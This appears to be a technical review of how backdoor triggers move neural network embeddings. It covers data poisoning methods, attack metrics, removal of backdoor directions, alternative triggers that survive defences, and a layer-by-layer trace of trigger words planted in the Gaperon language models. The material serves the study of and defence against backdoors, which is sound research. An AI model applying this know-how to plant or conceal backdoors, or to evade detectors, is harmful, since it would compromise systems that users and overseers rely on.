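# How backdoor triggers change the geometry of neural network embeddings

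## Backdoors, embeddings and the measures of distance

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a neural network before the network goes into use. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but it gives the answer the attacker wants when an input carries the trigger, a pattern or change that the attacker chose. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The class the attacker wants is called the target class. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the method to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers.

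A network computes an embedding of an image before classifying it. The embedding is a vector, often of several hundred numbers, that summarizes the input. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have embeddings that are close together, and the last layer assigns a class based on where the embedding lies. A trigger works by moving the embedding into the region of the target class. Researchers explain and detect backdoors by studying how far the embedding moves, in which direction, and where it ends up relative to ordinary members of that class.

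### Planting a backdoor by poisoning

The usual way in is the training data. A training set consists of $N$ inputs, each with a label. The attacker alters $M$ of them, with $M$ much smaller than $N$, and the ratio $M/N$ is the poisoning rate. In a dirty-label attack the attacker adds the trigger to inputs from other classes and relabels them as the target class. Training then runs as usual, and the network adjusts its parameters to lower its average error over clean and poisoned samples together. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write the result as the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

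$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)+\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,y_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers, $\delta$ the trigger and $y_t$ the target label. The term with $y_i$ keeps ordinary inputs in their proper classes, and the term with $y_t$ sends the same inputs to the target class once they carry the trigger. Both penalties can be low only if the network treats the trigger as a feature that outweighs the rest of the picture. The formula is an idealisation, since it pairs every clean input with a triggered copy, while real poisoning touches a small fraction of the data.

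That small fraction is usually enough to implant the backdoor. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to repetition. The trigger is a more dependable clue than the genuine features of a class because it is the same in every poisoned sample, while the genuine features vary from picture to picture. A bird class, for example, may include many species photographed from many angles.

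In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) explains that this makes the poisoned samples harder to notice but the backdoor harder to plant. Dirty-label poisoning produces mismatches such as a hateful tweet labeled "no hate speech", which looks wrong to anyone who inspects the training set. Clean-label samples avoid this mismatch, but because their content already fits their labels, the network can classify them correctly without using the trigger. NIST adds that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but considers them the more realistic threat because the attacker often has no control over labels. For instance, anyone can submit a program file to a malware-analysis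 platform, but antivirus signatures may determine its label.

Few defences have been tested on this harder case. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against dirty-label attacks. Most evidence that defences work is therefore about dirty-label backdoors.

### What the attacker and the defender can see

Poisoning requires little access. The basic attacker that Wang and colleagues describe can insert samples into the training set but sees neither the original samples nor the training process. Other attackers have much more access. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) considers a victim who lacks the computing power to train a model and unknowingly outsources the training to the attacker. Either way, someone has to put the trigger on an input once the model is in service,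 so NIST lists control of both training and test data among the requirements.

The defender's access to data and models depends on when the defence takes place. Before or during training, the defender has the training data but doesn't know whether any of it is poisoned. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) starts from this position. After training, the defender typically has the finished model but not the training data. Nearly 60% of the defences in the review by Abad, Krček and colleagues act after training, and 33% act during training.

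Even defenses applied after training differ considerably in what they assume the defender has. Iwahana and colleagues assume access to the model's parameters and a small clean data set, which in their experiments was 5% of the size of the training set. The detector of Wang and colleagues needs the model but no clean samples. The method in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the parameters of the last layer. A black-box defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs, so cannot study the embeddings.

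None of these defenders knows the trigger at first, so they have to infer from indirect evidence how it moves embeddings. A researcher who planted the backdoor can instead run the same picture with and without the trigger and compare the two embeddings.

### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. With $T(x)$ for the input $x$ plus the trigger, $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $t$ for the target class,

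$$\text{ASR}=P\big[\hat y(T(x))=t \,\big|\, y\neq t\big].$$

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* defines attack success rate only over inputs with $y\neq t$, which excludes those that already belong to the target class. Without this condition, a clean model with perfect accuracy on ten equally common classes would have an attack success rate of 10%.

The attacker wants both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy, as *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) explains. Attackers usually get both, so a defender who checks only clean accuracy gets almost no warning. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), attack success rates on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing ran from 0.967 to 1.000. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.0115 on the digits, and the largest loss on clothing was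 0.033. Iwahana and colleagues report similar results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Over six attacks, the average attack success rate was 99.71% at a clean accuracy of 93.73%.

A model trained only on clean labels still confuses similar classes, so a few triggered images reach the target class through ordinary error. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports this baseline error rate as 0.001 for trucks classified as deer and 0.061 for dogs classified as cats. A defence that lowers the attack success rate to 0.06 may therefore have removed the whole backdoor for dogs, but it has clearly left some of it for trucks.

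### From embedding to class

A classifier is two functions in sequence. The feature extractor $\varphi$, made up of all the layers except the last, turns an input $x$ into an embedding $z=\varphi(x)$. A linear layer then gives each class $k$ a score, or logit,

$$s_k(z)=w_k\cdot z+b_k,$$

with a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class. The class with the highest score wins. Since the scores are linear in $z$, the border between any two classes is flat: a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more.

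Suppose that a trigger changes the embedding from $z$ to $z+d$. The target class $t$ then beats class $j$ when

$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot z+(w_t-w_j)\cdot d+(b_t-b_j)>0.$$

For a clean input of class $j$, the terms without $d$ add up to a negative number, which the trigger's contribution $(w_t-w_j)\cdot d$ has to outweigh. Yu and colleagues use this decomposition but group the biases with the trigger's contribution, because training on poisoned data can also strengthen the backdoor by raising $b_t$.

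CLIP, a widely used image-text model, has no final layer trained for a specific classification task. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes, it has one encoder for images and one for text, and both map into the same space. Its contrastive training raises the similarity of each image to its own caption and lowers the similarity to other captions. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for every class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and the model picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, written $\langle u,v\rangle/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$ in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025). This is still a linear classifier, with weight vectors supplied by the text encoder, all vectors scaled to length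 one, and no bias. Only an embedding's direction affects the prediction, so a trigger that merely lengthened the embedding would not change it. Because $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$ for vectors of length one, the most similar text embedding is also the closest, which is not guaranteed for the weight vectors of an ordinary linear layer.

### The measures

For a set $S$ of embeddings, the centroid is the mean, and the cluster radius is the largest distance from the centroid to any member:

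$$\mu_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}z,\qquad r_S=\max_{z\in S}\lVert z-\mu_S\rVert .$$

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies both to the embeddings of triggered images. A small radius means the whole set is compact, but a large one is much less informative because a single stray point can inflate it.

The shift vector of an input is the movement that the trigger causes,

$$d_x=\varphi(T(x))-\varphi(x).$$

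Iwahana and colleagues call the same difference the trigger-activated change. Its average over many inputs is the backdoor direction, which equals the centroid of the triggered embeddings minus the centroid of the clean ones.

The logit margin of class $k$ compares its score with that of the strongest rival:

$$m_k(z)=s_k(z)-\max_{j\neq k}s_j(z).$$

It is positive exactly when the model predicts $k$.

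The boundary distance is the length of the smallest change to an embedding that alters the prediction. With a linear last layer and predicted class $k$, it is

$$\rho(z)=\min_{j\neq k}\frac{s_k(z)-s_j(z)}{\lVert w_k-w_j\rVert}.$$

*Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this geometric distance for each pair of classes. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines the distance as the smallest displacement that makes two scores equal, and extends it to earlier layers, where the border is no longer flat. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) calls the exact distance intractable for a deep network and approximates it by treating the scores as locally linear.

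Last comes the centroid gap, the distance between the centroid of the clean target class and that of the other clean classes:

$$G=\lVert\mu_t-\mu_{\neg t}\rVert .$$

Papers use "margin" to mean the logit margin, the boundary distance or the centroid gap. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) notes that the term refers, "often confusingly", to both differences in output scores and distances from the decision boundary. Liang and colleagues use it for the centroid gap.

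The three quantities respond differently to changes in a model. Doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles all logit margins but leaves predictions and boundary distances unchanged. Multiplying the embeddings by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten leaves every score unchanged but makes boundary distances and the centroid gap ten times larger. Networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and pass positive ones unchanged, allow this kind of rescaling, so raw values from one model are an unreliable guide to another. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* normalises its distances for this reason.

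### A worked example in the plane

Take two classes and embeddings with two coordinates, $z=(z_1,z_2)$. The source class, to which the clean input belongs, has its centroid at $(-2,0)$, and the target class has its centroid at $(2,0)$. Let the score of each class be

$$s_k(z)=\mu_k\cdot z-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

This is a linear layer with the centroids as weight vectors, and the nearer centroid always gets the higher score because $\lVert z-\mu_k\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2-2s_k(z)$. The source score is $-2z_1-2$ and the target score is $2z_1-2$, so the target's logit margin is $4z_1$. The decision boundary is the vertical axis, the boundary distance is $|z_1|$, and the centroid gap is 4.

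A clean source image sits at $(-2,0)$, with a target margin of $-8$. The trigger adds the shift vector $(5,3)$, which moves the embedding to $(3,3)$ and raises the target margin to $12$. The horizontal part of the shift supplies the entire gain of 20. A typical clean target sample, at $(2,0)$, has a margin of only 8, so the triggered image scores higher for the target class even though it lies $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}\approx3.16$ from the target centroid.

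| Embedding | Position | Target margin | Boundary distance | Distance to target centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source sample | (−2, 0) | −8 | 2 | 4 |
| Same sample with the trigger | (3, 3) | 12 | 3 | 3.16 |
| Same sample with a weaker trigger, shift (2.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Clean target sample | (2, 0) | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The weaker trigger leaves the embedding less than half as far from the target centroid as the strong trigger does, but produces only a sixth of the margin. Margin and centroid distance rank the two triggers in opposite orders because the margin here is half the difference between the squared distances to the two centroids, which is $(34-10)/2=12$ for the point $(3,3)$. An embedding can move away from both centroids without changing that difference. At $(3,30)$, the margin would still be 12, but the target centroid would be about 30 units away.

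Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit on what a trigger must contribute in a linear model. If the model gives every training sample, including poisoned ones, its label with a logit margin of at least $\tau$, the trigger must add at least $2\tau$, because it has to cancel the source class's lead of $\tau$ and then give the target class a lead of $\tau$. In the plane example, $\tau=8$, so the trigger must add at least 16, and the shift of $(5,3)$ adds 20. The limit applies only to movement across the border. Movement parallel to the border doesn't change the margin, and real networks have many more directions for it than a plane does. With ten classes and an embedding of 512 numbers, the differences between scores depend on at most nine directions, so an embedding can move along at least 503 others without changing any margin.

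Compactness is also separate from distance to the target class. If the trigger sent every source image to exactly $(3,3)$, the triggered embeddings would have a cluster radius of zero, but their centroid would still lie 3.16 from the target class's centroid.

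## How a trigger shifts the embedding of an image

Shift vectors differ from image to image because the network combines the trigger with the rest of the image. Averaging them cancels many of these differences and gives the backdoor direction. A researcher who knows the trigger can then add this direction to the embeddings of clean images, or remove it from the network, to test whether it controls the prediction.

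### From the average shift to the target score

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues compute this direction from clean images that the backdoored model classifies correctly, and scale it to length one:

$$\bar d=\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}},\qquad u=\frac{\bar d}{\lVert\bar d\rVert}.$$

Since the final layer is linear, a shift $d_x$ changes the score of class $k$ by $w_k\cdot d_x$, whatever the starting point. Now split each weight vector into a part along $u$ and a part $\hat w_k$ at right angles to it, so that $w_k=v_k u+\hat w_k$ with $v_k=w_k\cdot u$. The change in score becomes

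$$w_k\cdot d_x=v_k\,(u\cdot d_x)+\hat w_k\cdot d_x .$$

The term with $v_k$ is the effect of the common direction, and the other term depends on how the individual image's shift deviates from that direction. The second term averages to exactly zero over the whole set of images, because the average shift lies along $u$ and $\hat w_k$ is perpendicular to $u$. The average change in the score of class $k$ is therefore $v_k\lVert\bar d\rVert$. Abad and colleagues report that $v_k$ is large and positive for the target class and small for every other class, which is why the target score rises while the others change very little.

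To apply the argument to single images, Abad and colleagues have to assume that most shifts have a cosine of at least some sizeable $\lambda$ with $u$, and that the share of images for which this holds is close to the attack success rate. For those images, the common direction adds at least $v_t\lambda\lVert d_x\rVert$ to the target score. They expect the deviation term to be small because the embedding has so many dimensions. Two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.04$. Directions in a trained network aren't unrelated, though, so a small deviation term is plausible but not guaranteed.

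For example, suppose embeddings have three coordinates and there are three classes, cat, dog and the target class truck, with weight vectors $(4,0,0)$, $(0,4,0)$ and $(-2,-2,3)$ and no biases. A clean cat image at $(2,0,0)$ scores 8 for cat, 0 for dog and −4 for truck. Suppose the trigger's average shift is $(0,0,5)$, so that $u$ is the third axis, and this image's shift is $(0.2,-0.1,5)$. Its scores become 8.8, −0.4 and 10.8. The average shift added 15 to the truck score and the image's deviation from that average subtracted 0.2, while the cat and dog scores changed by less than 1.

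In the example, the embeddings of clean cats and dogs don't use the third coordinate. Abad and colleagues similarly describe real clean embeddings, excluding the target class, as a cloud that is thin along $u$. If the other classes hardly differ in that direction, it is of little use for telling them apart during training, and it mostly encodes the trigger.

Their evidence comes from a patch trigger, 100 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. They moved each clean embedding along $u$ in steps, continuing past the length of that image's own shift. The average probability of the target class was about 7% at the start, about 90% at 0.6 of the full length, and close to 100% at the full length and beyond. Between 0.3 and 0.7 of the full length, the probability varied a good deal from image to image.

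Moving an embedding along $u$ is thus enough to flip the prediction, but the curve doesn't show whether the target score rises or the other scores fall, because probabilities depend only on differences between scores. It also doesn't show whether $u$ represents the trigger or just the target class, since moving an embedding towards the centroid of any ordinary class also tends to make the network predict that class.

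### Adding and removing the direction in vision transformers

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier in the network. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. An extra classification token gathers information from the others, and the final layer takes only this token as input. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in these models, and each block adds its output to them.

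The models came from the public benchmark BackdoorBench and covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). At each layer, Karayalçin and colleagues averaged the difference between triggered and clean activations, once for the classification token and once for all tokens. They added this average to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images. For each model, they report the layer where the combined effect increases most from the previous layer. They didn't tune the strength, so a better choice of layer and strength might have a larger effect.

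A separate test edits the weights. For a direction $\hat r$ of length one and a matrix $W$ that writes into the tokens, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W .$$

Multiplying both sides by $\hat r^{\top}$ gives zero on the right, so the edited matrix's output has no component along $\hat r$. Karayalçin and colleagues edited the initial embedding layer and the output matrices of all the blocks. The table gives their averages for the 33 models whose original attack success rate was at least 90%.

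| Dataset | Models | Clean images sent to target, all tokens | Same, classification token only | Attack success before and after weight edit | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 96.5% | 59.3% | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 87.5% | 62.1% | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.5% | 89.0% | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% |
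| All | 33 | 93.7% | 67.6% | 97.7% → 6.7% | 82.8% → 82.0% |

Subtracting the direction was less effective than adding it. Subtracting it from all tokens of triggered images restored the original class for 53.8% of them, and subtracting it from the classification token alone did so for only 21.3%. The weight edit restored the original class for 64.7%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap to the trigger damaging the image.

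The exception is the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. This trigger is a fixed image mixed faintly into the whole picture. At a 5% poisoning rate, the edit only reduced the attack success rate from 99.5% to 53.9%. The success rate of every other attack fell below 5%, so the blended models account for most of the 15.9% in the table. A pattern that covers the whole picture looks different in each patch, so the network may need several features to recognise it. That can't be the full explanation, since the edit didn't have this problem with the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-10.

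Overall clean accuracy also hides damage to the target class. The paper's appendix lists that class's recall, the share of its genuine images that the model still recognises. In a CIFAR-100 model with a patch trigger called TrojanNN, recall dropped from 90% to zero after the edit. It dropped from 75% to 14% with WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the image, and from 91% to 70% with a BadNets patch. Losing one class in a hundred lowers clean accuracy by at most one point. An attack success rate of zero means much less in a model that no longer recognises the target class, and in these models the direction evidently encoded part of that class as well as the trigger. The CIFAR-10 evidence is clearer, because losing a whole class there would lower accuracy by about ten points, and it fell by only 1.5.

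Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, found much the same in convolutional networks. They tested 21 combinations of network, dataset and attack. For each, they averaged the shifts of 100 image pairs and subtracted the average at one of five depths in the network. In 10 of the 21, accuracy on triggered images returned to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The largest gap was 13.4 points, on a traffic-sign dataset with a trigger that changes with the input.

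Their results also indicate that, by the last block, the trigger has done more than add the same shift to every embedding. If that were all it did, subtracting the average shift there would restore the original classes. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller of their two networks, subtracting it there gave 50.6% accuracy for the blended trigger, against 93.0% at the earliest depth. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that late layers have already discarded some of the picture's own content, which subtracting an average can't bring back.

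All these measurements require a known trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues don't offer the weight edit as a defence. A defender would first have to recover the trigger, a problem called trigger inversion.

Ahlers and colleagues partly avoid this problem. Their practical method assumes that another detector has flagged suspicious inputs. It compares the centroid of the flagged inputs with that of 100 clean ones, and compares each flagged input with a blurred and recoloured copy, since such changes tend to damage a trigger more than genuine content. After ten flagged inputs, accuracy on triggered images ranged from 42% to 89%. For the blended trigger in the smaller CIFAR-10 network, it was 64%, compared with 93% when the trigger was known.

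*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack (2026)* applies the same averaging and weight editing to language models.

### The layers at which triggers take effect

For triggers that are the same in every image, such as patches, steering all tokens works best from the earliest layers. A vision transformer starts with a linear map of the pixels, so at that depth the average shift a fixed patch causes is close to a linear map of the patch itself, and adding that shift is close to adding the trigger. Steering only the classification token does almost nothing in these layers, because information about the patch has not yet reached that token.

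The classification token responds abruptly, with success usually climbing over two or three layers at a depth that depends on the trigger. For SSBA, whose faint pattern differs from image to image, the rise starts at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets. WaNet and BPP (which reduces colour precision) also reach the classification token earlier than fixed patches. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that these triggers make small changes all over the image, which the network can detect in each token separately, while a fixed patch requires features tied to its position.

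For triggers that vary with the input, all-token steering with a single average vector doesn't reproduce their full success in early layers, because these triggers change each image differently. Steering achieves this only in layers where the network has turned those changes into a common signal.

Karayalçin and colleagues checked the pattern in two other transformer designs, DeiT and Swin, with a BadNets patch and with WaNet. Steering all tokens again worked from the first layers for the patch and only after several layers for WaNet. Steering the classification token worked in the last few layers for the patch and from about the middle for WaNet. Swin has no classification token, so they used the average of all tokens.

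Ahlers and colleagues found a similar dependence on the trigger in convolutional networks, though they instead measured where subtraction best restores the original label. Subtraction worked best at early depths for patches and blended triggers, in the middle for WaNet, and at the last depth for InputAware, another trigger that changes with the input. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 89.7% between one depth and the next. A defender who looks only at the final embedding may therefore miss the depth where the shift is most consistent.

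### Detecting the shortcut from the weights alone

Some triggers take effect in early layers, which led Karayalçin and colleagues to a method for detecting backdoors without the trigger or any images. In a transformer, an early block can add to the embedding directly along the direction that the final layer uses to score a particular class. Ordinary recognition builds up over many layers, so a large early contribution towards a single class suggests a shortcut.

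For each class $i$, the method takes the row $c_i$ of the final layer and multiplies it by the output matrices $W$ of the first few layers. It then adds up the entries of $|c_i^{\top}W|$ that exceed a threshold $\tau$. This gives a score $s_i$, and the method compares the highest score with the second highest:

$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\sigma,\tau)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. A value of $Z$ above 3 marks the model as backdoored and the top class as the likely target. The check takes about a minute per model.

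The method easily detects WaNet and BPP under many choices of threshold and number of layers. SSBA is often borderline, and the method fails completely on patches such as TrojanNN. This fits the layer results, since information about a patch stays in the patch's own tokens for longer. Earlier defences for vision transformers look for unusual attention patterns and work well only on patches, so the method complements them. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the whole training process could avoid detection.

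### Why other patterns reach the same region

Many different pixel patterns can produce nearly the same shift. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ pixel values, and the embedding of a ResNet-18 has 512. For small changes the network is approximately linear, so a pixel change $\delta$ moves the embedding by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is a $512\times3{,}072$ matrix. At least 2,560 independent pixel changes therefore leave the embedding approximately unchanged. Adding any of them to a working trigger gives a different pattern with nearly the same effect. A pattern can also work without reproducing the shift exactly, as long as it moves the embedding across the boundary into the target class.

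Abad and colleagues call such patterns alternative triggers and compare them to collisions in a hash function, where two inputs give the same output. They say in their abstract that they prove alternative triggers exist, but their argument rests on assumptions about the direction and about how the network compresses its input, so it makes the claim plausible but isn't a theorem. The counting argument also applies to clean networks and to every class, and clean networks are known to have adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen by optimisation to cause a wrong answer. The argument therefore leaves open the more important question of whether a backdoor makes the target class easier to reach than it is in a clean network.

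Abad and colleagues looked for alternative triggers after defences had suppressed the original ones, again in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After BAN, a defence that fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers succeeded on 8.6% to 21.1% of images, depending on the attack, while the alternatives succeeded on 74.2% to 87.5%. After NAD, which trains the model to imitate the attention maps of a clean one, the original triggers succeeded on 7.9% to 10.4% and the alternatives on 63.4% to 85.0%. The target class can therefore remain easy to reach even when the original trigger rarely works.

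It's less clear how much of this is due to the backdoor. The patterns were specific to each image, which makes success easier than with one pattern for all images, and Abad and colleagues don't report running the same search on clean models. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) made that comparison for a related search, which succeeded on 79.3% of images in defended models and 61.7% in models that had never had a backdoor. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 93.9% and 85.0%. The gap was much wider on TinyImageNet, at 71.0% against 39.8%. Defended models are more vulnerable than clean ones, but on CIFAR-10 most of the success would probably occur without any backdoor.

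Zhu and colleagues compared activations before and after a defence in the neurons that respond most to the trigger. On their scale, a clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1. Many defended models kept high scores even when the original trigger almost never worked. In most cases, the search succeeded more often in models with higher scores.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested how quickly a defended model relearns its backdoor. After brief retraining on a few poisoned samples, attack success rates returned to about 82% and 85% in models treated with two leading defences, but stayed low in clean models. They also stayed low in models that had been fine-tuned on the true trigger with correct labels, averaging about 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10.

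That last result doesn't necessarily contradict Abad and colleagues' finding that alternative triggers often still work after similar fine-tuning on the true trigger. Min and colleagues test whether the original link between trigger and target class comes back, while Abad and colleagues test whether any pattern can reach the target class. Fine-tuning may well remove the link and leave the model with the weaknesses of an ordinary network. This is hard to rule out without testing the alternative patterns on a clean model.

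Karayalçin and colleagues tested directly whether ordinary adversarial examples, made without any knowledge of the backdoor direction, move activations along it. In a CIFAR-100 model with a BPP backdoor, 1,327 of 3,200 altered images ended up in the target class. In layer 7, their shifts had an average cosine of 0.84 with the backdoor direction, against 0.21 for the other images. For WaNet, only 128 images reached the target class, but their average cosine was 0.72, against −0.18 for the rest. For a BadNets patch, the average was 0.08 in both groups. Small optimised changes can thus move activations in the same direction as a subtle, spread-out trigger, but those that reach the target class of a patch backdoor mostly do so by moving activations in other directions.

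The same method can also undo a trigger. When Karayalçin and colleagues applied it to triggered CIFAR-100 images, between about a fifth and a half returned to their original class. In the later layers, the changes pointed against the backdoor direction, often with a cosine below −0.5, even when the image ended up in neither its original class nor the backdoor's target class.

An undirected search seems to find the target class more readily in some networks than in others. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that only 1.03% of the images altered this way reached the target class in a ResNet-18. Karayalçin and colleagues found a share of 38% in their vision transformer. The two experiments differ in more than the network, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Still, a defender can't take the absence of errors toward the target class as a sign that a model is clean.

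### Curved embedding spaces

Subtracting and averaging embeddings makes sense in flat space, where a given step covers the same distance everywhere. Some models instead place embeddings in hyperbolic space, which suits hierarchies and other tree-like data. A common version is the Poincaré ball, the set of points less than one unit from the origin. A tiny step at $x$ in the ball has its ordinary length multiplied by $2/(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)$, which is 2 at the centre and grows without limit towards the boundary.

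Baheri (2025), in *Geometry-Aware Backdoor Attacks*, works out what this does to a trigger. Start at distance $r$ from the origin and move outward by $\kappa$ in ordinary coordinates. Adding up the factor along the way gives the hyperbolic length of the shift:

$$D=\int_r^{r+\kappa}\frac{2}{1-\rho^2}\,d\rho=\ln\frac{1+r+\kappa}{1-r-\kappa}-\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa}{1-r}.$$

A step of 0.04 has a hyperbolic length of 0.08 from the centre, about 0.53 from $r=0.9$ and about 1.63 from $r=0.95$. An ordinary average of shift vectors would therefore mix movements of very different hyperbolic lengths. The theorem applies to coordinates inside the ball, but it does not show how changing an image's pixels changes those coordinates.

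The closer an embedding is to the boundary, the less a shift of fixed hyperbolic length changes its ordinary coordinates. A detector that responds smoothly to those coordinates therefore responds less to the shift. Baheri notes that a detector based on hyperbolic distance doesn't have this weakness.

Baheri proves a lower bound on how far a defence that pulls embeddings back towards the centre must move clean embeddings. Suppose that a trigger pushes embeddings outward by a hyperbolic distance $s$, and that the defence pulls a share $\beta$ of them back by at least $\alpha s$. Suppose also that the strength of the pull depends only on the distance from the centre, measured as $\operatorname{artanh}\lVert x\rVert$, and changes with that distance at a rate of at most $L$. The defence must then move at least a share $\beta$ of clean embeddings by $(\alpha-L/2)s$ or more. If the classifier uses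 distance from the centre to tell inputs apart, its outputs on clean data change as well.

The experimental support is weak. Baheri tested text from online newsgroups, not images, and placed the points in the ball artificially. Attack success was 93% near the centre, 91% in the middle and 97% near the boundary, a small and uneven increase. Trigger size also varied with position, so these figures don't isolate the effect of curvature.

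## How a trigger is carried inside language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas an image classifier gives one answer for a whole picture. A trigger in the prompt works by changing which token comes next. Researchers have traced this most closely in Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models whose developers planted two harmless triggers.

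### The residual stream and the last token

Like a vision transformer, a language model keeps a vector for every token, and each layer adds to it, in two steps. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, adds the result of a computation on that token's vector alone. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$,

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)}=h_i^{(\ell)}+a_i^{(\ell)}+m_i^{(\ell)},$$

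where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. In Gaperon-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, it has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

After the last layer, the last token's vector corresponds to the embedding in an image classifier, with every possible next token as a class. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this is the only vector that can draw on the entire prompt. A trigger anywhere in the prompt must therefore change this vector to change the next token.

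Each Gaperon trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the pretraining data contained 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, and the triggers worked 99.3% and 99.0% of the time in the 24-billion-parameter model.

### Three phases in the French trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through Gaperon-8B. Their main tool was activation patching, which takes three runs. The first has the trigger at the end of an English prompt. The second replaces the embeddings of the trigger's nine tokens with random noise, so the model no longer prefers French. The third repeats the second but restores one component's activation from the first. With $L$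 for the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, the component's contribution is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{corrupt}}}{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{corrupt}}}\times100\%,$$

where "clean" means the run with the intact trigger.

In the first phase, attention heads assemble the trigger. Restoring the vectors of all the trigger tokens recovered about 100% of the effect from layer 0 onwards. When only the last token's vector was restored, recovery rose gradually over layers 3 to 7, so the information moves to the last token in those layers. The effect is spread across many heads. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of it, and the strongest ten together accounted for 20–25%.

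Scrambling the nine tokens removed these effects, but reordering the three words mattered much less. The trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% in four other orders and 69.8% when the words were reversed. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first combine the tokens of each word and then add the words together. This would make word order mostly irrelevant, but a plain sum wouldn't explain the drop for the reversed order.

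The starting layer is less certain than the rest. Noise often made the model produce garbled text, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated some tests by replacing the trigger with common English words. With word replacement, restoring the last token's vector at layer 3 recovered 47%, compared with 1% under noise. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

In the second phase, the signal stays in the last token's vector while little seems to act on it. No MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 made a positive contribution. To check that the signal was still there, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the last token's vector at a single layer of a triggered run with its corrupted version. Whichever layer they chose, this removed about 95% of the French advantage when the corruption used English words and over 100% when it used noise. A large drop was inevitable at the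 last layer, because the prediction depends only on that vector. The result is more informative at the middle layers, because later heads could have fetched the trigger again from its other tokens. Attention in layer 17 does contribute, by 22% on average, but the amount varies widely between prompts and the role of this attention is unclear.

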